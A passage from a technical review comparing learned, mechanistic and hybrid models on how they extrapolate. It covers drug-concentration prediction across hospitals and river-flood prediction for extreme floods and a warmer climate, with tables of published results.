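The oracle and the mechanism share the same four equations, so the mechanism's equations have the right form and the hybrid only has to correct their constants, as in the pendulum test. Sahinovic and colleagues point out that compartment models assume that the drug mixes instantly in the central compartment, which severely limits their accuracy in the first few minutes of an infusion. The test covers only those minutes. In a real patient, both the mechanism and the oracle would be wrong in ways that no choice of constants could correct, and the hybrid's advantage might be smaller.

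The simulation also made the learning problem easier. Meir and colleagues trained the networks on exact effect-site concentrations, which no hospital could measure, and describe no measurement noise or unexplained differences between patients with the same covariates. This probably helps the neural ODE most, because it has the most to learn from the data. The result therefore doesn't show that a purely learned model would also beat the hybrid on familiar patients if the data were a few noisy blood samples from each patient.

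Another problem is that MIMIC-IV includes many intensive care patients, for whom the oracle is itself extrapolating. Sahinovic and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied how critically ill patients process propofol, so none of the existing models applied to them.

Tests on measured concentrations give mixed support to the oracle. *Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion with the Eleveld Model in Opioid-Sparing and Opioid-Free Anaesthesia* describes a trial in which Vellinga and colleagues used the Eleveld model to dose 25 children, 25 adults, 25 older people and 25 obese adults. The bias stayed within ±20% in every group except the older people, where it reached −27%. *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol*, a systematic review, cites a study of 50 patients that did not show that the Eleveld model predicts plasma concentrations better than the Schnider model or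 another older model. The oracle thus seems reasonably accurate in obese adults but less accurate in older people, who make up the entire extreme group, and a hybrid that matched it perfectly would have the same bias.

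## Tests on real patients from other hospitals

In the simulated propofol test, the hybrid had the smallest dose error in both shifted groups. Checking that result on real patients requires measured drug levels, preferably from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Few researchers run such tests. *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation* (2026) reviewed 115 studies of dosing models for tacrolimus, a drug that prevents transplant rejection, and found that only ten reported external validation.

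The usual mechanistic tool in this field is the population model. It consists of compartment equations, formulas that link the equations' parameters to covariates, and an allowance for unexplained differences between patients. If a patient's drug level is already known, Bayesian estimation can adjust the parameters to that patient.

In 1995, Brier and colleagues compared a population model with a neural network for predicting peak concentrations of gentamicin, an antibiotic. *Deep compartment models* (Janssen, Leebeek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network had less bias for peaks between 2.5 and 6.0 micrograms per millilitre, but the population model was more accurate outside that range, where the network had no training data. Concentrations are outcomes rather than covariates, but later researchers have looked for the same reversal in new patients.

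### Equal in Michigan, unequal in Boston

*Mechanism‐informed machine learning for individualized tacrolimus dose adjustment* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared purely learned, mechanistic and hybrid models. The training data were 4,311 trough concentrations (tacrolimus levels just before the next dose) from 1,624 people in their first week after a kidney transplant at the University of Michigan. The researchers applied the models, without retraining, to 611 measurements from 164 patients at the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC-IV database.

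The Boston patients were about as old as the Michigan patients (54 versus 52 years on average) but weighed less (82 versus 87 kg). They received less tacrolimus (10.1 versus 11.8 mg a day) and had a lower average trough concentration (6.7 versus 9.7 ng/mL). Half of them were white, compared with two thirds in Michigan.

The researchers used two learning methods, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The purely learned versions predicted the trough directly. The hybrid versions predicted it through the equation

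C(t) = Σ α·Dᵢ·e^(−k(t − tᵢ)),

where Dᵢ is the dose given at time tᵢ, k is the elimination rate and α converts the remaining drug into a concentration. The GRU estimated both α and k for each patient. The trees estimated only α, with k fixed at 0.0578 per hour, so half the drug remains after 12 hours. If a patient takes the same dose D every 12 hours, the trough approaches α·D·(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which equals α·D. A patient with a steady trough of 10 on doses of 5 mg therefore has an α of 2, and the model predicts a trough of 8 on doses of 4 mg.

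| Model | Mean squared error, Michigan | Mean squared error, Boston | Within 20% of the true level, Michigan | Within 20%, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid GRU | 7.81 | 6.09 | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Hybrid trees | 7.89 | 5.95 | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| Purely learned GRU | 7.85 | 6.84 | 54.8% | 55.5% |
| Purely learned trees | 7.98 | 7.27 | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| Population model | 9.27 | 8.96 | 48.5% | 46.3% |

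In Michigan, the equation made almost no difference. In Boston, the purely learned GRU's mean squared error was 12% higher than the hybrid GRU's, and the purely learned trees' error was 22% higher than the hybrid trees'. The researchers traced this to how the models' predictions changed with the dose. The purely learned trees' predictions changed in irregular steps as the dose rose, and doubling the dose did not consistently raise the purely learned GRU's prediction. The hybrids' predictions were proportional to the dose by construction.

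The mean squared error fell in Boston for every model, mainly because the concentrations there were lower and less varied. R² also fell for every model, from 0.54 to 0.40 for the hybrid GRU, but it too depends on the spread of the outcomes. The Boston R² values imply a standard deviation of about 3.2 for the measured levels, while the table of patient characteristics gives 2.3. If 2.3 is correct, every model did worse than always predicting the Boston average. The share of predictions within 20% is easier to interpret, and by that measure the hybrids lost no accuracy.

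The mechanistic population model had the largest mean squared error in both cities, whereas in the extreme propofol group the mechanistic model did better than the purely learned ones. One reason may be that the Boston patients were not very different from the Michigan ones. Another may be that the researchers had to remove the genetic covariates from the published population model because they lacked the data. Adding more mechanism to the hybrid trees did not always help either. When the trees used a value of k that the population model had estimated for each patient, their error in Michigan rose from 7.89 to 9.45.

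### When the new hospital gives a different dose

A much larger failure occurred when Verhaeghe and colleagues applied their piperacillin models from Ghent to the 15 patients in Groningen, where the standard dose was a quarter lower. The table gives the median absolute percentage error of their best learned model, which used boosted trees, and of a published population model.

| | Ghent | Groningen |
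|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no earlier drug level | 17% | 68% |
| Population model, no earlier drug level | 41% | 40% |
| Boosted trees, earlier level known | 13% | 37% |
| Population model, earlier level known | 26% | 27% |

The trees did far better than the population model in Ghent and clearly worse in Groningen, while the population model's performance barely changed. The reversal is less clear in the root mean squared error. For predictions made without an earlier level, the trees still had the lower error in Groningen (44 mg/L, compared with 50 for the population model).

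Ghent used a single dosing scheme that set the dose by kidney function, so the training data contained almost no information about the effect of a different dose. Dose was also not among the inputs that the researchers' selection procedure kept. The trees therefore predicted roughly the concentrations that Ghent's doses would have produced, and these predictions were on average 31 mg/L too high.

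The lower dose seems to account for much of the error. In a rough calculation, multiplying every prediction by 0.75 to match that dose would reduce the median overprediction from 68% to 26%. Several factors could explain the remaining 26%. The Groningen patients were sicker, with a median organ-failure score of 12 instead of 5, and the hospital measured kidney function from 24 hours of urine instead of 8. The body also removes piperacillin partly through a process that saturates, so lowering the dose by a quarter lowers the concentration by more than a quarter.

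Verhaeghe and colleagues tried subtracting the average error from the predictions. The trees' median error fell to 21% without an earlier level and 18% with one, both better than the population model. But they calculated this correction from the same 46 concentrations they tested it on, and they note that it needs checking on new data.

Training on several doses does not necessarily solve the problem, because doctors choose the dose to suit the patient. Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues showed this in a simulation (*Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, 2026). They gave 800 mg mostly to patients who eliminate the drug quickly and 400 mg mostly to the others, so both groups ended up with similar exposure. A flexible model can learn from such data that dose has almost no effect. An existing neural ODE design learned a dose effect 0.46 times the true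 one. For patients observed on 800 mg, it overpredicted the exposure at 350 mg by a median of 88%.

Their own "dose-event" model keeps the amount of drug and the patient's physiology in separate parts of its internal state, and a dose can change only the drug amount. The model has no prescribed compartments or elimination law. Its dose effect was 0.81 times the true one, and its median overprediction was 8%. So part of a mechanistic model's benefit can come from this separation rather than from a particular equation.

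A model's accuracy at the current dose is also weak evidence of its accuracy at another dose. In a second simulation, of tacrolimus patients seen at two visits, an earlier neural ODE had a median error of 11.9% at the observed dose and 60.4% at an alternative dose, although both doses were within the training range. The main remedy was to train on pairs of visits by the same patient at different doses. The researchers' "dose-shift" model, trained this way, had an error of 13.2% at the alternative dose. Bayesian estimation had an error of 9.9% with the right elimination equation but 29.5% with a wrong one, even though the wrong equation fitted the observed dose almost as well.

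### Cohorts in which the equations made little difference

Maurel and colleagues also tested a purely learned neural ODE on real kidney recipients. The training data were 137 concentration profiles from 32 people, and the outside cohort had 72. The models used three blood samples to estimate a patient's total exposure over one dosing interval. The neural ODE's root mean squared percentage error was 8.0% in the original cohort and 10.5% in the outside one. The Bayesian estimator in clinical use had errors of 9.2% and 11.6%.

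The purely learned model kept its small lead in new patients, which is evidence against a general advantage for mechanistic models. But the task required little extrapolation, because the models received three samples from the same interval and the dose did not change. The original score was also inflated, because almost every test profile came from a patient who also had profiles in the training set.

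A harder test used one visit to predict exposure at the next, when the dose had often changed. The dose-shift model had a median error of 32.6% when trained only on simulated patients, and 21.1% after further training on real patients other than the one being tested. Bayesian estimation had an error of 24.5%, and assuming that exposure would stay the same gave 23.4%. These differences are uncertain because there were only 32 patients, but the poor result before the further training suggests that models trained only on simulated patients may predict poorly for real ones.

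People with haemophilia A lack clotting factor VIII and receive it by injection. Janssen and colleagues built a hybrid in which a neural network sets the four parameters of a two-compartment model. They trained it on 110 surgical patients and tested it on 62 from a separate trial. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 units per millilitre of the measured factor VIII level, or within 0.02 for very low levels. The hybrid was accurate for 22.0% of measurements, or 23.1% with an extra blood marker as an input, and the population model for 21.9%. In a simulation with 120 training patients and three measurements each, the hybrid was accurate for 97.8% of measurements, so the difference between simulated and real patients was far larger than the difference between the models.

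A later study, *On inductive biases for the robust and interpretable prediction of drug concentrations* (Janssen, Bennis and colleagues, 2024), compared models with different amounts of built-in physiology. It used cross-validation on 69 patients with haemophilia, so it tested how well the models learn from little data rather than how well they transfer to another hospital.

| Model | Root mean squared error (units per decilitre) |
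|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 19.5 |
| Network that sets compartment parameters | 14.8 |
| The same, with limits on the parameters | 14.1 |
| The same, with two parameters shared by all patients | 13.9 |
| Separate small networks for different covariates | 13.0 |
| Best population model | 13.7 |

Each patient had only three measurements, at about 4, 24 and 48 hours after the dose, so the peak just after the injection came before the first measurement. In a simulation with similar sampling times, networks without limits matched the three measurements well but predicted peaks as high as 1,340 units per decilitre for some patients. Even a hybrid with the right compartments can therefore extrapolate badly if the data don't determine its parameters.

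### Population models can fail too

Conventional population models also lose accuracy in new patients. Wang and colleagues tested six methotrexate models in 51 children with leukaemia, and none met their criteria of a mean and median error within 20% and a relative root mean squared error of at most 30%. The lowest relative root mean squared error was 63%, and using the children's earlier drug levels did not lower it.

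The researchers suspect that some of the bias came from applying covariate effects beyond the range of the original patients. The published ranges suggest that this can't explain the worst case, a model with a median error of 442%. That model was developed with data from 304 children weighing 5.8 to 93 kg, and those in the new study weighed 9.5 to 62 kg. The doses differed more, with 5 to 8 grams per square metre of body surface in the original study and 1 to 5 grams in the new one. The model also used weight as its only covariate and left very large differences in clearance unexplained.

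Models of the same drug can give very different predictions for the same patients. *Population pharmacokinetics of dalbavancin* (2026) tested several models of this antibiotic on patients in Nantes. Without any measured drug levels from these patients, the models had relative root mean squared errors of 50% to 116%. Two models by the same lead author had median errors of −5% and −55%.

*Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a model fitted to critically ill women from several hospitals. In both the training data and an independent dataset, the median error stayed within about 5%. The median absolute error was below 34% when predictions didn't use an earlier drug level, and about 19% or less when they did. Using data from several hospitals may have helped, because the data cover more than one set of local practices,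 but comparing studies of different drugs and patients can't prove it.

Another approach is to combine the population models. In *A machine learning framework for precision dosing of daptomycin*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used nine of them to simulate 90,000 treatments with this antibiotic, then trained boosted trees on the results. In 20 real patients with infections, the trees had a mean absolute error of 23.5%, compared with 29.3% to 105.5% for five of the population models. In 19 patients on a blood-filtering machine, the trees' error was 22.3%, compared with 24.1% for the one relevant population model.

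A purely learned model did better than the mechanistic models that had generated its training data. The trees' root mean squared error in infected patients was 60% lower than the five population models' average, the headline figure, but only about a third lower than the best model's. The researchers also based the simulated patients' weights and ages on their own clinical database, which may have made the training data resemble the test patients.

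### Separating patient mix, prescribing and laboratory methods

A new hospital usually differs from the training hospitals in several ways at once. Its patients may be older or sicker, its doctors may aim for different drug levels, and its laboratory may use a different assay. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a review of 173 studies, lists poor generalisation across clinical settings among the main limitations of AI dosing models.

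Only the change in patient mix is a plain covariate shift. A change in prescribing can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on the model's inputs. In the piperacillin test, the dose was not an input, so patients with the same recorded covariates had lower concentrations in Groningen than in Ghent, which is concept shift. If the dose had been an input, the same change would have been a covariate shift, with many test cases outside the training support. A new assay changes the recorded outcome even if the patients and their treatment stay the same. Janssen and colleagues removed 13 patients from their haemophilia data because they had received a factor VIII product for which the assay was known to give readings that are too low.

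Stratifying the results can separate the effect of patient mix from other causes. Suppose a model's average error at the original hospital is 10% for the 80% of patients with normal kidney function and 20% for the 20% with reduced function, or 12% overall. At the new hospital, 60% of patients have reduced kidney function and the overall error is 22%. If the error in each group had stayed the same, the overall error would have been 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16%. So 4 of the 10 extra percentage points come from the patient mix and 6 from changes within the groups.

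Yu and colleagues broke down the errors by race, which they regard as a partial stand-in for a gene that affects how fast the body removes tacrolimus. The hybrid GRU's average error went from +4.5% in Michigan to −2.3% in Boston for white patients, and from +5.8% to −3.9% for Black patients. The bias changed sign within both groups, so the difference in racial mix can't be the main reason for the change.

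With several covariates, the strata soon become too small, and reweighting is more practical. The tester gives each original patient the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_original(x),

and recomputes the model's error on held-out original patients. In the kidney example, patients with reduced function get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the others 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted error is again 16%. The cost is precision. The effective number of patients is (Σw)²/Σw², so 1,000 original patients with these weights provide about as much information as 500 unweighted ones. Reweighting also fails where the original hospital had no similar patients, because no weight can make up for a missing group.

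Any remaining gap suggests differences in prescribing, laboratory methods or unrecorded patient characteristics. If the hospitals' doses overlap, comparing only patients on doses used at both can show the effect of prescribing. Splitting each blood sample and testing it at both laboratories can reveal a difference between assays.

### Whether the models gave any warning

In the piperacillin test, the trees' prediction intervals barely widened at the new hospital, although their predictions were less accurate there. Wider intervals would have made the model safer to use. Without an earlier drug level, the average predicted standard deviation was 23.5 mg/L in Ghent and 25.5 mg/L in Groningen. Verhaeghe and colleagues compared the intervals' stated coverage with the share of true values that fell inside them, across all coverage levels. The average gap rose from about 3 percentage points in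 Ghent to 31 in Groningen.

They also tested a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty can grow with distance from the training data. Its average predicted standard deviation rose only from 41 to 43 mg/L. This version's inputs were creatinine clearance, serum creatinine, albumin and bilirubin, and the first three had broadly similar values in the two hospitals. The most important difference between the hospitals was the dose, which was not among the inputs.

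Intervals can also be too narrow even when the hospital stays the same. When Maurel and colleagues simulated dose changes, the dose-shift model's 95% intervals contained the true exposure for only 46% of patients. The researchers advise against using such intervals before recalibrating them.

An OOD detector, which flags patients who differ from the training data, would have had the same blind spot in Groningen if it had checked only the model's inputs. In Boston it might have raised a false alarm. The average albumin level there was 4.15 grams per decilitre, 1.8 standard deviations above the Michigan average. If albumin is roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the Boston patients were above the level that only 2.5% of Michigan patients exceeded. Yet the hybrids predicted about as well in Boston as in Michigan. A detector responds to unusual covariates whether or not they matter to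 the prediction, so it is more useful when unusual patients are harder to predict, as they were at the five Dutch heart-valve hospitals.

Measuring a few drug levels at the new hospital is a more direct check. In Groningen, the trees' predictions were on average 31 mg/L too high, and the standard deviation of the errors was about 31 mg/L. With one measurement from each of ten patients, the standard error of the average error would be about 10 mg/L, small enough to detect a 31 mg/L bias before anyone used the model to choose a dose.

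## Floods beyond the training record and rivers in a warmer climate

Rivers provide much more real data for testing extrapolation than drug dosing does. Gauges have recorded the daily flow of many rivers for decades, including rare floods, so researchers can leave those floods out of training and check predictions against the recorded flows. Hydrologists also have well-developed purely learned, mechanistic and hybrid models that they can compare on the same rivers.

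The mechanistic model in most of these comparisons is HBV, a Swedish model from the 1970s. It treats a catchment, the area that drains into a river, as a few connected stores of water. Snow collects in one store and melts at a rate c·(T − T₀) when the air temperature T is above a threshold T₀. Rain and meltwater then reach the soil. If the soil holds an amount S out of a possible S_max, a share (S/S_max)^β of the new water passes to deeper stores. Each deeper store releases water in proportion to its contents. The model conserves water, so all incoming water must evaporate, stay in a store or leave through the river.

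The purely learned model is an LSTM that predicts flow from a year of daily weather and fixed properties of the catchment, such as slope and soil type. One network is usually trained on hundreds of catchments at once. In the hybrid, an LSTM with similar inputs sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, and the prediction is the average of their flows. The LSTM can change β and one evaporation parameter from day to day.

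HBV is fairly simple, and better mechanistic models now exist. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, built one with 35 parameters per catchment and no neural network making daily predictions. In held-out years its median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) was 0.863 in Britain and 0.765 in the United States, compared with 0.869 and 0.751 for an LSTM. The held-out years were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't test extrapolation, but it means a poor result for HBV may not apply to mechanistic models in general.

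### An early test and its two readings

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested the common belief that learned models fail on floods larger than any in their training data. They trained an LSTM only on years when flow did not exceed the five-year flood, which a river has a 20% chance of exceeding in any given year, and tested it on years when flow did. For comparison, they also trained and tested it on ordinary periods with floods of all sizes.

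They compared it with two mechanistic models, the Sacramento model and the US National Water Model, and with an LSTM constrained to conserve water. The table gives medians across 498 US catchments. The bias is for the highest 2% of flows, and a negative value means the model predicted too little flow.

| Model | NSE, ordinary test | NSE, rare-flood years | High-flow bias, ordinary test | High-flow bias, rare-flood years |
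|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7.2% | −17.4% |
| Water-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13.1% | −24.1% |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −15.6% | −31.1% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13.0% | −20.4% |

The NSE rises in the rare-flood years because flow varies more, so the high-flow bias, which grew for every model, is more informative here.

Later papers cite this study for opposite conclusions. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that LSTMs outperform mechanistic models on extreme events. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that learned models tend to degrade more than well-calibrated mechanistic ones.

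The table supports the first reading, since the LSTM had the highest NSE and the smallest high-flow bias in the rare-flood years. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing the size of the error with its growth. The LSTM's high-flow bias grew by 10.2 percentage points, which falls between the two mechanistic models, at 15.5 for the Sacramento model and 7.4 for the National Water Model. However, Frame and colleagues couldn't refit the National Water Model without the large floods. Its developers had calibrated it on 2009 to 2013, which overlaps with the test years, so its result isn't directly comparable.

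The water-conserving LSTM was as accurate as the ordinary LSTM on the ordinary test but unexpectedly less accurate in the rare-flood years. In those years it underestimated high flows by 24.1%, compared with 17.4% for the ordinary LSTM. Enforcing a correct physical law therefore made extrapolation worse. Later work on individual floods suggests that errors in the rainfall data are one reason.

### Floods above the five-year level

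Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the experiment with HBV, an LSTM and the hybrid on 531 US catchments with 34 years of daily data each. They fitted a standard statistical curve to each river's yearly maximum flows and used it to estimate the size of the flood for each return period. They trained on the 9,489 catchment-years that stayed below the five-year flood and tested on the 3,429 that exceeded it. The LSTM takes 365 days of weather as input, so they also left a 365-day buffer between training and test periods. The buffers took up the remaining 5,136 catchment-years, 28% of the data.

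The longest return periods are uncertain, because estimating a 100-year flood from 34 years of data is itself extrapolation. An error in the flood-frequency curve can put a flood in the wrong return-period class, although it doesn't change the flood's measured size.

The limit also applied to each river separately, while the LSTM and the hybrid learned from all the rivers together. A flow that is unprecedented for a river in a dry region may be ordinary for one in a wet region, so these two models may have trained on flows of that size elsewhere. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues calibrated HBV on one catchment at a time, so its calibration used no flows from other rivers.

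Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. The researchers then picked out 17,580 flood peaks and computed the absolute percentage error of each:

- For peaks with return periods of 1 to 5 years and 5 to 25 years, the LSTM was slightly better than the other two.
- For 25 to 50 years and 50 to 100 years, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equal.
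- For more than 100 years, all three models were about equal.

To measure training noise, the researchers trained the LSTM and the hybrid from five random starts. In the three classes above 25 years, the hybrid had the lower median error in seven comparisons, the LSTM in three, and they tied in four. The two models differed less from each other than the random starts did, so these results don't show that either model extrapolates better to rare floods, whereas the hybrid was clearly better in the simulated propofol test.

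None of the models was accurate enough to rely on for floods above the 100-year level. The typical error was close to 60%, so a model might predict 40 millimetres a day when the true flow was 100. The percentage error was no larger than for floods between the 50-year and 100-year levels, but it amounts to more water in a larger flood.

### Why the models underestimated the largest floods

The models had similar errors for different reasons. Hydrologists often express flow as a depth, the daily volume of water leaving a catchment divided by the catchment's area, so that they can compare it directly with rainfall. For a catchment of 100 square kilometres, 1 millimetre a day is about 1.2 cubic metres per second.

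**The LSTM's predictions came close to their upper limit.** Its output weights limited its predictions to 83.9 millimetres a day, and the highest flow it predicted was 78.9. For a flood of 200 millimetres a day, even a prediction at the limit would be 58% too low. The effect was clearest in a group of wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better than the LSTM on floods above the 100-year level. Of the ten catchments there with the largest errors, seven had floods above the limit.

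HBV's stores can hold any amount of water, so the hybrid has no such ceiling. It predicted higher peaks than the LSTM and had slightly smaller errors on the most extreme flows, but its predictions were still too low. In two of the four very large floods that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined closely, enough rain had fallen to account for the flow, but the hybrid had no fast path to the river and released the water too slowly.

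In HBV, all water has to pass through the stores. If a store releases 30% of its contents each day, 200 millimetres of water produces a flow of 60 millimetres on the first day, 42 on the second and 29 on the third. All the water eventually comes out, but the peak is too low.

The LSTM inside the hybrid could partly compensate by changing β, but β reached the limit the modellers had set. When the soil is half full, a quarter of the new water passes through it if β = 2, and half does if β = 1. If the range stops at 1, the model can't pass on more than half, however hard it rains. The same weakness may explain why the LSTM alone did better than the hybrid in the dry central United States, where rain from short, intense storms can run straight off the surface.

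**The recorded rainfall was too low.** In the other two floods, both in Oregon, more water left through the river than was recorded as rain. A model that conserves water can't reproduce such a flood unless its stores already hold enough. An LSTM doesn't have to conserve water, so it can learn that floods tend to be larger than the recorded rain suggests. This would also explain why forcing an LSTM to conserve water made it less accurate in rare-flood years. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also consider that the extra water may have come from snowmelt, in which case HBV failed because its snow store didn't reproduce the melt.

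A newer hybrid model supports the fast-path explanation. In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) let rain run off the surface when it falls faster than the soil can absorb it, and widened the range of a parameter that controls fast release. Together, these changes barely raised the median NSE, from 0.706 to 0.710, but they lowered the error at flood peaks in every return-period class. The improvement was largest in small, dry catchments, as expected if the fast path had been missing there.

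This hybrid also had a peak error about a third lower than an hourly LSTM's (59.4%) on floods above the 100-year level, even though the LSTM had a slightly higher overall NSE (0.726). But the two models used different rainfall data, which could explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues also didn't exclude large floods from training, so the result applies to rare floods in later years rather than floods beyond a fixed limit. The comparison of the hybrid with and without its fast path is stronger evidence, because both versions used the same rainfall.

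### Storms of rising intensity

Leaving large floods out of training gives an LSTM a lower ceiling than it would have in practice, since nobody building a real forecasting system would discard such data. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the floods in the training data and made the test storms more extreme. They trained an LSTM and the hybrid on Swiss catchments, chose 201 days of heavy rain in 25 of them, and replaced the rain on those days with design storms, the rainfall that engineers expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years.

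The LSTM couldn't predict flows above 73 millimetres a day, although its training data included 66 days with higher flows, the largest of them 183. Including large floods in training therefore doesn't remove the limit. Those 66 days made up about 0.01% of the training data, so fitting them had little effect on the average error that training minimises. In the tests, the LSTM's predictions never exceeded 60 millimetres a day, even when the researchers gave it 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days.

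A larger network and more data raised the ceiling, but the highest flow that the network reached rose more slowly:

| Network and training data | Ceiling (mm/day) | Highest flow reached | Largest flood in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units, Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 units, Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 units, Switzerland and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |

The researchers also gave extra weight to the largest error during training. This raised the ceiling to about 101, but the flows the LSTM reached in the tests didn't rise correspondingly, and its median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75.

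For the strongest one-day event in each of the 25 catchments, rain increased by an average of 43% from the 50-year to the 300-year storm. The LSTM's predicted peak flow rose by 25% and the hybrid's by 48%. In the three catchments with the highest flows, rain rose by 39%, the LSTM's predicted peak by only 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. The share of rain that reaches the river fell in the LSTM's predictions, whereas hydrologists would normally expect it to stay the same or grow in a larger storm, because more of the ground is already saturated.

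Even in the largest one-day storms, only about half to three quarters of the LSTM's memory units were close to their limits. Baste and colleagues found that most of the one-day storms did not stay in the memory, because the gate that controls new content filtered them out or the gate that controls old content discarded much of what was stored. The ceiling formula doesn't capture this, which helps to explain why the LSTM stopped at 60, below its ceiling of 73.

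The LSTM inside the hybrid also levelled off. HBV's parameters then stopped changing, but its equations still turned extra rain into extra flow, which limited the error. With fixed parameters, however, the hybrid's response is close to a straight line, so it will also underestimate the largest floods if the true response gets steeper as the ground saturates.

Nobody has measured the flows that these design storms would cause, so the test can show only which response is more plausible. On the 201 real storms, before the researchers replaced the rain, the LSTM was slightly more accurate than the hybrid, with a root mean squared error of 1.08 millimetres a day compared with 1.22.

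### The HydroTuring tests

HydroTuring, released in November 2026, applies the same idea to many models through 37 tests of whether a model obeys the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. One test multiplies the largest storm in an artificial weather record by up to ten and checks that between 10% and 105% of the added rain runs off. Li and colleagues ran released weights from a line of LSTMs developed for global flood forecasting. Only 35 of the 526 millimetres of added rain (7%) ran off, although the soil in the simulated catchment could hold at most 320 millimetres. In a simple exact model, between 56% and 100% of the added rain ran off.

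Overall, AI-based models passed 74% of the tests that applied to them, and mechanistic models passed 76%. This similarity is weak evidence about purely learned models, because only one of the seven AI-based models, the LSTM, was purely learned. The others were a hybrid built on HBV and five saved versions of a network that conserves water by design. The LSTM passed 5 of its 11 tests (45%), while the other six together passed 93 of 122 (76%).

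Built-in physics did not guarantee sensible behaviour either. The hybrid passed the extreme-rain test but failed six others, and in one run it produced 10,040 millimetres of runoff from 8,686 millimetres of rain. The five versions of the water-conserving network closed their water budgets almost perfectly, yet each failed two to six other tests. In one version, making a storm larger increased the runoff by 1.17 times the added rain.

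The LSTM's results also depend on how Li and colleagues chose its inputs for an invented catchment. The LSTM needed inputs that the tests don't supply, so they derived some from the available weather and set some catchment properties to the training average. They acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a model has broken a physical law or is far outside its training data. Either would be a problem for a forecaster facing an unprecedented storm, but a test on real catchments would be more convincing.

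### Training in a cool period and testing in a warm one

A warmer climate changes the weather inputs, whereas a flood limit selects years by their outcome. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained models on 918 catchments in and around the Alps with data from 1960 to 1990, then tested them on data from 2000 to 2023. In the typical catchment, the test period was 1.4 °C warmer than the training period, and its five warmest years were 2.0 °C warmer.

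They tested the LSTM and the hybrid only on catchments left out of training. They used two versions of HBV. The regional version predicts a catchment's flow with parameters taken from ten similar catchments, and the local version uses parameters fitted to the catchment's own flow from 1960 to 1990.

Besides the NSE, they used the Kling-Gupta efficiency,

KGE = 1 − √((1 − r)² + (1 − s)² + (1 − b)²),

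where r is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, s the ratio of their standard deviations and b the ratio of their means. A perfect model scores 1. The table gives the medians:

| Model | NSE, 1960–1990 | NSE, 2000–2023 | NSE, five warmest years | KGE, 1960–1990 | KGE, 2000–2023 | KGE, five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
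| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| HBV, regional | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| HBV, local | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The hybrid lost less accuracy than the LSTM, but the LSTM still had the highest NSE in every period, and the hybrid matched its KGE only in the five warmest years. The LSTM lost accuracy mostly because it predicted too little flow and too little variation in flow. Its mean predicted flow fell from 99% to 94% of the observed mean, while its correlation with the observed flow barely changed.

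For high flows, the hybrid did become more accurate than the LSTM in the warm period. On days in the top 1% of flow, the LSTM's underestimate grew from 8% in the cool period to almost 14% in the warm one, while the hybrid's grew from 12% to 13%. In the five warmest years, the hybrid underestimated these flows by 11% and the LSTM by 13%.

Equations alone may not protect a model against warming. The local version of HBV has the same kind of equations as the regional one, but its KGE fell by 0.05 in the typical catchment, as much as the LSTM's, while the regional version's fell by 0.02. Some of the local version's loss is probably unrelated to climate, because the researchers computed its score for 1960 to 1990 on the same data they had used to fit it.

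A weaker form of this problem might affect the LSTM. Its test catchments were new, but the test years, 1960 to 1990, were the same as in training, and neighbouring rivers respond to the same storms. A flexible model could benefit from this overlap more than a rigid one and then lose the benefit in any later period, warm or cool. A test on cool years that the models hadn't trained on would separate this effect from the effect of warming.

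The hybrid could also adapt, because Bohl and colleagues ran it separately for each period and its LSTM could set new values for HBV's fixed parameters from the warmer weather. This advantage is legitimate, since the hybrid didn't use any flow measurements from the new period, but neither version of HBV had it.

### How strongly the models respond to warming

A planner who wants to know how much water a river will carry in a warmer climate needs the change in flow to be right. Bohl and colleagues compared the observed change in mean flow since 1960–1990 with the change that each model predicted:

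| | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | −4.6% | −9.4% |
| LSTM | −8.5% | −12.6% |
| Hybrid | −7.6% | −10.1% |
| HBV, regional | −5.0% | −7.4% |

The LSTM overestimated the decline in both periods. The hybrid came close to the observed change in the warmest years, but over the whole warm period it overestimated the decline almost as much as the LSTM did. For high flows, the hybrid and HBV were within about 1.5 percentage points of the observed changes in the typical catchment, while the LSTM again overestimated the decline.

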